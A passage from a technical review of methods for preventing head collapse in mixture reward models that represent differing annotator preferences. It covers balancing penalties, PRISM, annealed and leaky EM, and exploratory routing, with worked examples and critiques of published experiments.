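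That second stage works against the entropy term. It freezes the heads and retrains the router on 50 examples per attribute, each with a description of what the user wants. The router's target weight for head $k$ is proportional to its previous weight times $e^{-L_k/\tau}$, where $L_k$ is the head's loss on the example. With $\tau=0.001$, the value for HelpSteer2, a loss 0.01 nats lower than another head's multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The entropy term can therefore influence how the heads form, but it doesn't prevent the final router from putting most of its weight on one head. After this stage, accuracy was 78.3% on HelpSteer2 and 82.2% on RPR.

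### Balancing the average gate

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared load-balancing penalty in robot control, with four heads and a coefficient of 0.01. It reports that without the penalty, the router collapsed onto one head within 1,000 of the 10,000 training epochs. This is the most direct evidence that balancing prevents collapse in a neural reward model, but the paper gives this result in one sentence, with no table or figure. Even total collapse would add only 0.0075 to the loss, so if the account is right, a very small penalty was enough to prevent it.

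Robots trained on PrefMoE's rewards averaged 77.4 on simulated locomotion tasks when the reward model had one head, 81.6 when it had two and 84.3 when it had four. PrefMoE's advantage over the one-head model was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and grew as the number of annotators increased to 100.

However, PrefMoE can't represent disagreement between annotators. It mixes rewards instead of likelihoods,

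$$r(\sigma)=\sum_k g_k(\sigma)\,r_k(\sigma),$$

and the gate depends only on the robot's trajectory $\sigma$. Two annotators who judge the same pair of trajectories always get the same prediction, so PrefMoE is a single reward function with an elaborate architecture. Its gains could come from extra capacity or from averaging out label noise.

A gate that takes information about the person as input doesn't have this limitation. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) models choices about who should get humanitarian aid first, using eight linear heads and a gate whose inputs are each participant's language, country and answering habits. The penalty is the entropy term on the batch-average gate, with a coefficient of 0.01. Trained on 93 million simulated choices, the model recovered the planted groups well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, but few preference datasets have so many choices or so much information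 about each annotator.

### PRISM's equal weights and uncertain heads

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, avoid a balancing penalty by fixing the weights. (Their model has no connection to the PRISM dataset of conversations.) PRISM is a mixture of Gaussians over scores: head $k$ gives each response a mean score $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$, which expresses how unsure the head is. In the first stage of training, every head has a weight of $1/K$, and the probability that head $k$ gives to a choice of $y_w$ over $y_l$ is approximately

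$$p_k=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y_w)-\mu_k(y_l)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(s_k(y_w)^2+s_k(y_l)^2\big)}}\right).$$

If a head keeps getting some kind of comparison wrong, training can raise its standard deviation, which moves its prediction toward 50% and shrinks the gradient on its means. Zhou and colleagues limit the standard deviation to between 0.3 and 5, so the score difference is divided by a number between 1.03 and 4.5. A score difference of 3 gives a probability of 95% at the lower limit and 66% at the upper limit.

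This gives a head that predicts probabilities near 0.5 some protection from starvation. If seven heads give a choice a probability near 1 and the eighth gives it 0.5, the eighth still gets 6.7% of the responsibility, about half an equal share. But the protection depends on treating each comparison separately. If each annotator has a single type and makes 20 such comparisons, the eighth head's responsibility would be below one in a million.

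In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues freeze the heads and train a router that reads the prompt. The router's training likelihood also compares one head's score for the chosen response with another head's score for the rejected one. These comparisons between heads are questionable because the first stage determines only score differences within a head, so the heads may have different zero points. With equal weights on eight heads, seven eighths of the likelihood would come from comparisons between heads.

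PRISM scored 79.1% on HelpSteer2 and 83.2% on RPR, compared with 78.3% and 82.2% for MiCRo on the same base model. The RPR difference is about seven of 699 test pairs. Versions with 4, 8 and 12 heads all beat a single head, though scores fell slightly when $K$ was too large. Zhou and colleagues don't separately test the fixed weights or the standard deviations in the first stage, so the result could come from either of them or from the heads' orthogonal starting weights.

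Three language models, each trained from a different base model on PRISM's rewards, scored 3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. When equal weights replaced the router after the heads were trained, the scores fell to 2.75, 5.0 and 18.7. Equal weights may help heads to form, but they discard useful information once the heads have specialized.

PRISM's heads were not all distinct either. Zhou and colleagues describe what each of the eight heads does, and they describe heads 0 and 1 the same way, as responding to complexity and verbosity.

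### Rewarding disagreement between heads

A diversity penalty acts on the heads directly. One version subtracts from the loss

$$\frac{\beta}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}\mathbb E\big[(p_k-p_l)^2\big],$$

where $p_k$ and $p_l$ are two heads' probabilities for the same comparison. None of the four models above includes such a term.

The bonus can create types that don't exist. With one comparison per annotator, opposite tastes cancel out, so two heads that predict 90% and 10% fit indifferent annotators exactly as well as two that predict 50%. Any positive $\beta$ then drives the heads toward predicting 100% and 0%. With more comparisons per annotator, false types fit the data worse, but the bonus can still produce a small split. By the splitting condition, a small separation barely lowers the likelihood when annotators are all alike, so the bonus outweighs the loss. The bonus also has zero gradient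 when the heads are identical, so they still need to be initialized differently.

Another version penalizes the squared cosine between the heads' weight vectors. This pushes the heads to be orthogonal, which is the wrong goal if two types have opposite preferences. Heads that correctly weight brevity at 1.39 and −1.39 have a cosine of −1, so they would get the maximum penalty.

### A population divided ten to one

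Forced balanced assignment replaces the penalty with a constraint. If $\ell_{ik}$ is the log-likelihood of annotator $i$'s choices under head $k$, the assignment solves

$$\max_{\gamma\ge0}\sum_{i,k}\gamma_{ik}\,\ell_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\gamma_{ik}=1,\quad\sum_i\gamma_{ik}=\frac NK.$$

Every head gets the same number of annotators, so no head can be left without any. If one head scores 5 nats higher than the others for every annotator, that lead no longer affects the assignment, because only differences between annotators determine which head each one goes to.

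Requiring heads to take equal numbers of annotators causes problems when the types differ in size. Suppose 1,000 annotators pick the shorter answer 80% of the time, another 100 pick it 20% of the time, and each makes 20 comparisons. With two heads, each must take 550 people. One gets the minority plus the 450 majority annotators who happened to pick the shorter answer least often, and it predicts the shorter answer 63% of the time. The other predicts it 86% of the time. Both heads favor short answers, so neither represents the minority, and chance determines how the majority is split. The next assignment ranks everyone in the same order, so the error is permanent.

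A strong penalty has a similar effect. In this population, the two correct heads fit better than the pooled solution by about 0.052 nats per comparison, but their unequal weights raise the entropy term by 0.39 compared with equal ones. If the loss is averaged over comparisons, any coefficient above 0.13 therefore gives two identical heads a lower total loss than the correct pair. The added penalty is nearly four times the gain in fit at a coefficient of 0.5 and less than a tenth of it at 0.01.

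*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero et al., 2022) found a similar problem in networks that learn features from unlabeled data. Several popular methods implicitly favor clusters of equal size, which can hurt performance when the classes are unbalanced. Favoring clusters whose sizes follow a power law gave better features on such data. For reward heads, a developer who knows roughly what share of the data each group makes up could replace the target of $1/K$ with those shares.

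More heads can also help. With eleven equal groups of 100 annotators, one head can serve the minority, but the majority takes up the other ten. A minimum group size requires fewer heads. If each of two heads must have at least 55 annotators, neither can sit idle, and the majority doesn't have to split.

### Weak and decaying penalties

The natural reply to the ten-to-one objection is to keep the penalty weak or reduce it during training. Candocia and colleagues provide the best evidence on how strong the penalty can be, though they tested only linear experts on data where the inputs reveal the groups. They fitted 16 experts to data from six groups and penalized the average gate's divergence from uniform, with 20 runs at each penalty strength. Without a penalty, all runs succeeded when the groups were equal in size, and 85% succeeded when they were unequal. A coefficient of 0.1 left those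 rates unchanged. At 0.4 and above, the success rate fell to between 25% and 45%.

The unequal case only partly tests whether small groups are preserved. Its smallest group had an expected 0.01 members among 10,000 data points, so no method could have found it. The next smallest had a 7% share, and a fit that missed it would have failed the success criterion, so the weak penalty evidently did not erase a group of that size. But the groups were far apart, and there were more than twice as many experts as groups. Surplus experts were also easy to remove when the weights were free. Candocia and colleagues could cut the unpenalized models to about six experts without losing accuracy, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

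A penalty that prevents starvation when each comparison has its own type may be too weak when each annotator has a single type and a long record. In the starvation example, one untrained head is indifferent and the other has random rewards. If every comparison has its own type, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 keeps the random head's weight at about 10% instead of letting it fall to zero. With one type per annotator and 20 comparisons each, the same coefficient keeps it at only 0.2%, if the loss sums each annotator's comparisons and the penalty counts once per annotator.

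Reducing the penalty over time could avoid this conflict. In the ten-to-one example, suppose a developer trains with equal groups until the heads predict 86% and 63%, then removes the constraint. Hard assignment with full M-steps moves the majority annotators back a few at a time, and after six rounds the heads predict about 80% and 21%, almost exactly the true rates. Neural heads may not recover so easily, because a head that has memorized its 450 majority annotators fits them better than the correct head does, so those annotators would stay with it. Candocia and colleagues tested only constant penalty strengths, and neither Shen and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues describe a schedule that reduces the penalty.

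## Do soft, leaky or annealed assignments help?

An alternative to penalizing unequal weights is to change the assignments so that a head still learns from annotators whom another head fits better. Annealing starts with nearly equal responsibilities and sharpens them during training. Leaky EM gives every annotator a small fixed weight in every head, and exploratory routing sends some annotators to heads that don't fit them best. In simple models, each of these methods can keep a head learning when hard assignment would leave it with too little data. The only direct evidence from neural reward heads concerns leaky EM in simulated robot control, where it helped with a pretrained encoder and gave mixed results without one.

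### Annealed EM

Annealed EM changes only the E-step. It raises each head's mixture weight and likelihood to a power $b$ between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\big(\eta_k\prod_j p_k(i,j)\big)^b}{\sum_l\big(\eta_l\prod_j p_l(i,j)\big)^b}.$$

At $b=1$ this is ordinary soft assignment, and near $b=0$ every head gets the same responsibility. Training starts at a small $b$ and raises it in steps to 1, running EM at each step from the current heads. With equal mixture weights, a head that leads by 5 nats on an annotator has a responsibility of 0.99 in ordinary EM but only 0.62 at $b=0.1$, so the other head still gets 38% of the training weight.

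The power also stops a component's lead from compounding through the mixture weights. With a constant lead of 5 nats, the odds settle at 1.7 to 1 at $b=0.1$, instead of growing 148-fold at each iteration. This works only if the power applies to the mixture weights as well as the choice probabilities; otherwise the log-odds still grow by half a nat per iteration.

*Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) studies mixtures where each record is a count of successes in several yes-or-no trials, much like an annotator's repeated binary choices. For small $\alpha$, annealed EM with $b=1/(1+\alpha)$ has almost the same solutions as maximizing the log-likelihood plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the responsibilities. Annealing therefore acts like a bonus for keeping annotators' component assignments uncertain, and the bonus vanishes at $b=1$. The paper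 finds annealed EM more stable in practice than directly optimizing the objective with the entropy bonus. *Dual-Homotopy Framework for Constrained EM Algorithm* (2026) also credits the extra entropy with making annealed EM less sensitive to its starting values.

### The heads merge before they separate

With a small $b$, every head trains on nearly the same weighted data, so all the heads move to the pooled solution. They separate only once $b$ passes a threshold, which follows from the splitting condition. Ordinary EM multiplies a small gap between heads by the ratio of the variance of the annotators' scores to the curvature. Annealing multiplies that ratio by $b$, so the gap grows only if

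$$b>\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i S_i^2}.$$

In the brevity example, where the two types pick the shorter answer 80% and 20% of the time, the threshold with $m$ comparisons per annotator is

$$b=\frac{0.25}{0.16+0.09m}.$$

This is 0.24 for ten comparisons and 0.05 for fifty. With one comparison it is exactly 1, so the heads never separate.

Past the threshold, the heads separate quickly. With ten comparisons per annotator and full M-steps, they settle at these predictions:

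| $b$ | Rates at which the two heads predict the shorter answer |
|---|---|
| 0.23 or less | 50% and 50% |
| 0.25 | 63% and 37% |
| 0.3 | 72% and 28% |
| 0.5 | 79% and 21% |
| 1 | 80% and 20% |

Annealing helps with bad initializations because it first merges the heads at the pooled solution, including any that would otherwise have starved. The merging also erases good initializations, so a developer with a trustworthy warm start should begin above the threshold or skip annealing.

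The threshold also depends on how many comparisons each annotator makes. An initial value of $b=0.1$ is well below the threshold with ten comparisons, but with fifty the heads can already separate at that value, so the initialization still matters.

Merged heads need a perturbation to separate again. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) reports that all the cluster centers coincided to within $10^{-7}$ at the start of annealing. In the brevity example with ten comparisons and $b=0.3$, a gap that small would take about 57 iterations to grow to 0.1. Adding a little noise to the heads at each new value of $b$ would make them separate sooner.

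Annealing first separates heads along the direction with the highest ratio of variance to curvature, which tends to favor large groups. If the two types in the brevity example occur in a ratio of ten to one instead of equally often, the threshold with ten comparisons rises from 0.24 to 0.41. By the time annealing reaches that threshold, two heads may already have split the majority along some other difference.

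With many features, the heads can also fit noise first. Suppose 1,000 annotators with identical tastes each compare ten pairs of responses that differ in 100 unrelated features. By a standard result on random matrices, some direction will have a ratio of about 1.7 by chance, so the heads would start to fit noise at $b\approx0.58$. With roughly 1,100 features, the chance ratio would match the 4.24 produced by the real difference in brevity.

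### Thirty years of annealing

Ueda and Nakano introduced annealed EM in 1994 in *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, deriving it from statistical physics, with $1/b$ as the temperature. They tested it on 100 points from two Gaussians with means of $-2$ and 2 and fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7. From two bad starting points, ordinary EM fitted each component to the other's group. Annealed EM found the right solution both times, in 43 iterations, compared with 12 and 19 for ordinary EM. The test is easier than it looks, because with learned weights the wrong solution would have been a harmless label permutation. Ueda and Nakano also warn that the algorithm can stop at a saddle point, and they recommend searching along the steepest direction to escape it.

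Later results on annealing are mixed. *Fitting large mixture models using stochastic component selection* (2021) reports that annealing led to better solutions for ordinary EM and two randomized versions of it, but made no difference to two others. In the k-means experiments, annealing sometimes led to a different solution than ordinary k-means did from the same initial centers. *Deterministic Approximate EM Algorithm* (2020) proves that annealed EM converges for exponential-family models, which don't include mixtures of neural heads.

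The speed of annealing also matters. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies models that approximate a distribution with several peaks and may miss some of them. If the starting temperature is high enough, the chance of missing a peak depends essentially on how fast the temperature falls. Starting hotter with the same number of steps therefore isn't necessarily safer, because the temperature has to fall faster.

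### Annealing with neural heads

Neural networks with several heads often use winner-takes-all training, in which every head predicts and only the head with the best prediction learns from the example. This is hard assignment with one type per example, and it leaves some heads unused. In *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning*, Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) instead weight each head by $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$ and lower the temperature $T$ toward zero. For squared error, they prove that the heads stay merged until $T$ falls to twice the largest variance of the target in any direction. This threshold is the same ratio of variance to curvature as in the reward model.

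Perera and colleagues tested annealing with five heads on ten regression datasets. It lowered the best head's squared error on seven datasets and raised it on three. On a dataset of buildings' energy use, the error fell from 1.25 to 0.28, but many of the other differences were within the variation between runs. When the task was to separate two speakers' voices, ordinary winner-takes-all training collapsed with some random seeds. Its average score over three seeds was 16.3 decibels, with a standard deviation of 0.59, while annealing scored 16.9 with a standard deviation of 0.13. With three speakers, the methods did equally well. Perera and colleagues call the temperature schedule a limitation because it is hard to tune and depends on the optimizer and learning rate.

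*Compote* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to data closer to preferences. Its model uses three heads on a shared network to predict the next product that an Amazon customer will review. With annealing, the heads' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 to 0.64, depending on the product category. The similarity was 1.00, meaning that the heads were identical, when every head trained equally on every example and also when a learned router chose one head per customer history. Annealing also improved the rankings. For video games, a standard ranking score was 4.01 with annealing and 3.78 with either alternative.

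The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of annealing, because it doesn't include winner-takes-all training without annealing. Also, nothing in training makes heads differ if they all train equally on every example. Each of the three heads specialized in a different part of the catalog, and this division was almost the same for every customer. That is useful for recommendations, but it doesn't identify types of people.

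A reward mixture shouldn't lower its temperature to zero, as these methods do. If all annotators are alike, the variance of their scores equals the curvature, so heads stay merged up to $b=1$ and separate beyond it. Lowering the temperature to zero is the same as raising $b$ to infinity, so the heads would separate into annotator types that don't exist. In winner-takes-all training this separation is intended, since the heads are supposed to cover different outcomes even for a single person.

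Nobody seems to have published a test of annealed EM on a mixture reward model. *The Sign Estimator* uses hard assignment throughout, and Bohne and colleagues use ordinary responsibilities computed on each minibatch. The extra computing time may be one reason. Raising $b$ from 0.1 to 1 by 40% at a time, as Ueda and Nakano did, requires eight values of $b$. With three EM iterations at each value, training a four-head model like EM-DPO would take about 24 hours instead of five on eight H100 GPUs.

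Much of this work is avoidable, because below the threshold all the heads would match the pooled solution. A developer could train one pooled model, estimate the threshold from its residuals, and make slightly different copies of the model just before the heads would start to separate.

### Leaky EM

Kim and colleagues combine hard assignment with a constant leak in PREC, their method for learning a few reward functions from many robot users. In the M-step, a user's labels have a weight of 1 in the assigned head and 0.05 in every other head. Heads with few users therefore also learn from everyone else:

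| Users assigned to the head, out of 30 | Share of its training weight from other users |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 15 | 5% |

These shares assume that every user gives the same number of labels.

A leak can undo starvation, at least in the linear model of Sinha and Chatterjee. In the one-dimensional example with group optima at $-1$ and $+1$, hard assignment moves the first head from 0.2 to 0 and leaves the second at 3. With a leak of 0.05, the second head also drifts toward 0, but more slowly. Once it falls below 2, it is closer to $+1$ than the first head is, so the group with that optimum switches to it and the heads specialize. They settle at about $-0.90$ and $0.90$ instead of $-1$ and $1$, because each head still trains a little on the other group.

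This bias is worse for minorities. Suppose one annotator in eleven picks the shorter answer 20% of the time and the rest pick it 80% of the time. Even with perfect assignments, a third of the minority head's training weight comes from the majority, so the head predicts that minority annotators pick the shorter answer 40% of the time. With 20 comparisons per person, nearly everyone would still be assigned to the right head. Removing the leak for the last few iterations should therefore correct the rewards without undoing the groups.

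Perera and colleagues used a similar leak in their multi-head experiments and found the same pull toward the average. With a weight of 0.1 for losing heads, the best head's error was higher than under plain winner-takes-all training on six of the ten datasets and lower on four. In voice separation, a leak with a weight of 0.05 improved the score for two speakers but lowered it from 10.1 to 9.4 decibels for three.

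A leak doesn't necessarily prevent memorization either. Users in PREC label different clips, so a flexible enough head could memorize one user's labels and still fit everyone else's. Each network in a PREC head has about 33,000 weights, but 30 users with 50 labels each give only 1,500 labels. Dropout and short training probably do more than the leak to limit memorization.

### What the theorem about leaky EM covers

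Kim and colleagues prove that leaky EM never lowers a certain objective. Let $L_{ik}$ be the probability that head $k$ gives to all of user $i$'s labels, and let $q_{ik}$ be the training weights from the M-step, scaled to sum to one for each user. With two heads, they are 0.952 and 0.048. The objective is

$$\sum_i\Big[\sum_k q_{ik}\log(\eta_kL_{ik})-\sum_k q_{ik}\log q_{ik}\Big].$$

The EM objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The E-step picks the assignments that maximize this objective, and the M-step raises it further. Since the objective can't exceed zero, its value converges. This still holds when an M-step is only a few gradient steps, provided that each M-step improves the objective, which noisy minibatches don't guarantee.

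The proof also requires fixed mixture weights, so it doesn't cover versions that add a prior on the weights or rebalance the groups. Fixing the weights is still useful because it prevents a head that falls behind from also losing mixture weight.

The theorem doesn't rule out collapse. It also covers a leak of zero, or ordinary hard EM, which can improve its objective at every step while one head is assigned almost no users. The objective can also rise without the likelihood rising. If one head fits a user 20 nats better than the other, the other head's poor fit lowers the objective by about 1 nat, so maximizing the objective favors less distinct heads than maximizing the likelihood would.

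### PREC's experiments

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d). Each user has weights on three features of a movement, such as stability or energy efficiency, and labels a short clip good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5. In the clustering test, every user labeled 50 clips. The silhouette score, which runs from $-1$ to 1, measures how close users' true weights are to those of their own group compared with the nearest other group.

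| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on the clips each user liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| K-means on weights estimated separately for each user | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC did best on average, even though it doesn't use the three true features and the method in the second row does. But the table has no version of PREC without the leak, so it can't show what the leak contributed.

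PREC's large advantage with five groups is also ambiguous, because collapse can raise a silhouette score. Some of the test populations had only two or three real groups. K-means with five clusters has to divide those groups, which lowers its score, while PREC can leave heads without users. On Ant, PREC's score rose from 0.62 with three heads to 0.65 with five, which could happen if some of the five were empty. Counting the heads with users would show whether they were.

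To measure the effect on behavior, Kim and colleagues trained one robot policy per head and scored it by the true preferences of the users assigned to that head. PREC with three or five heads generally did better than either a single shared reward model or separate models for each user. This largely held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC's advantage depends on labels being scarce. On Hopper, it clearly beat both alternatives with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500 labels, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction.

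An ablation removed the leak, the pretrained encoder or both. These are the average scores of the least satisfied 30% of users:

| Robot | No pretraining, no leak | No pretraining, leak | Pretraining, no leak | Pretraining, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Ant | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.564 | 0.510 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.188 | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.481 |

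The ablation also reports the arithmetic and geometric means of all users' scores, which makes twelve results. The leak improved all twelve with the pretrained encoder but lowered seven without it, including all three on Hopper, where users' average score fell from 0.680 to 0.643.

One of the seven is doubtful because the geometric mean for Ant with neither component is 0.421 and the arithmetic mean is 0.413, but a geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same scores. Kim and colleagues call the version with neither component the weakest, but the Hopper and HalfCheetah results contradict this.

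The leak's value therefore seems to depend on the features the heads share. The gains on Walker2d are large enough to matter, but we can't tell from satisfaction scores whether the leak worked by keeping heads in use, by reducing overfitting or in some other way. The experiments also compare only leaks of 0 and 0.05.

### Sending annotators to unused heads

A leak trains every head on everyone. Sinha and Chatterjee instead send whole clients to a model that isn't their best, and work out when this rescues a starved model. Suppose each update moves a model a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the average optimum of its clients. If clients from the wrong group shift that average by at most $c$, then after $E$ updates the model's distance from its own group's optimum is at most

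$$(1-\eta)^E d_0+c,$$

where $d_0$ is the initial distance. This is a simplified form of their bound. The model needs many updates, and most of them have to come from one group. If the bound is less than half the distance between the two optima for both models, each group prefers its own model.

Their simplest exploratory rule, Rank Hedge, sends a client to its best model with probability 0.8 and to its second-best with probability 0.2. Using this rule forever would leave a large bias. In the example with optima at $-1$ and $+1$, the models would settle at $-0.6$ and $0.6$.

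Each client therefore learns when to explore. It uses EXP3, an algorithm that shifts probability toward options with lower observed losses, to choose between Rank Hedge and always taking the best model. It keeps each choice for a block of rounds so that the models have time to change before it measures the result.

In linear regression with 80 clients, EXP3 recovered both models in every tested case where the standard rule had failed. In half of these cases it did so by block 1, before the clients could have learned much. The clients' probability of always taking the best model later rose from about 0.5 to 0.9. EXP3 therefore mostly learned to stop exploring after the initial random exploration had found both models.

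Exploration also worked with other simple predictors. It usually recovered three groups in a classification task with linear models, and it kept two linear models in use on California housing data. The housing version added a rule that sends clients to the least-used model when its share gets too low, and another that keeps them there for several rounds.

With the small neural network on FEMNIST, occasional visits weren't enough because the idle model improved too slowly to keep its clients. Sinha and Chatterjee added hysteresis, which keeps a client with an idle model for at least five updates. After that, the client stays until the model's loss is within 0.005 of the best alternative's loss or the client reaches an update limit.

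They also tested synchronized entry. Before training, each client makes a trial update to a model that has less than 20% of the data. If the updated model's loss is at most 0.7 above that of the client's current best model, the client joins it. All such clients join in the same round, so an idle model gets many updates at once from clients for which there is some evidence of a good fit.

With synchronized entry, 42 of 54 runs ended with two usable models on both training and held-out data, compared with none under the standard rule. Success depended on the idle model's initial quality. Judged by held-out loss alone, every run succeeded if the idle model started at least 55% of the way from a weak network to one trained on the altered clients. An untrained reward head would not have this advantage. When the idle model started further from the trained network, synchronized entry had a higher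 test loss than the standard rule.

The version without synchronized entry did worse, but it also limited each stay to 160 updates instead of 800, so the shorter stays could explain some or all of the difference.

When applying the trial update to reward heads, a developer should train the trial copy on half of the annotator's comparisons and measure its loss on the other half. Sinha and Chatterjee use the same training data for both the update and the loss. Their trial is a single small step, but a flexible reward head trained for longer could reach a low loss by memorizing the annotator's labels.
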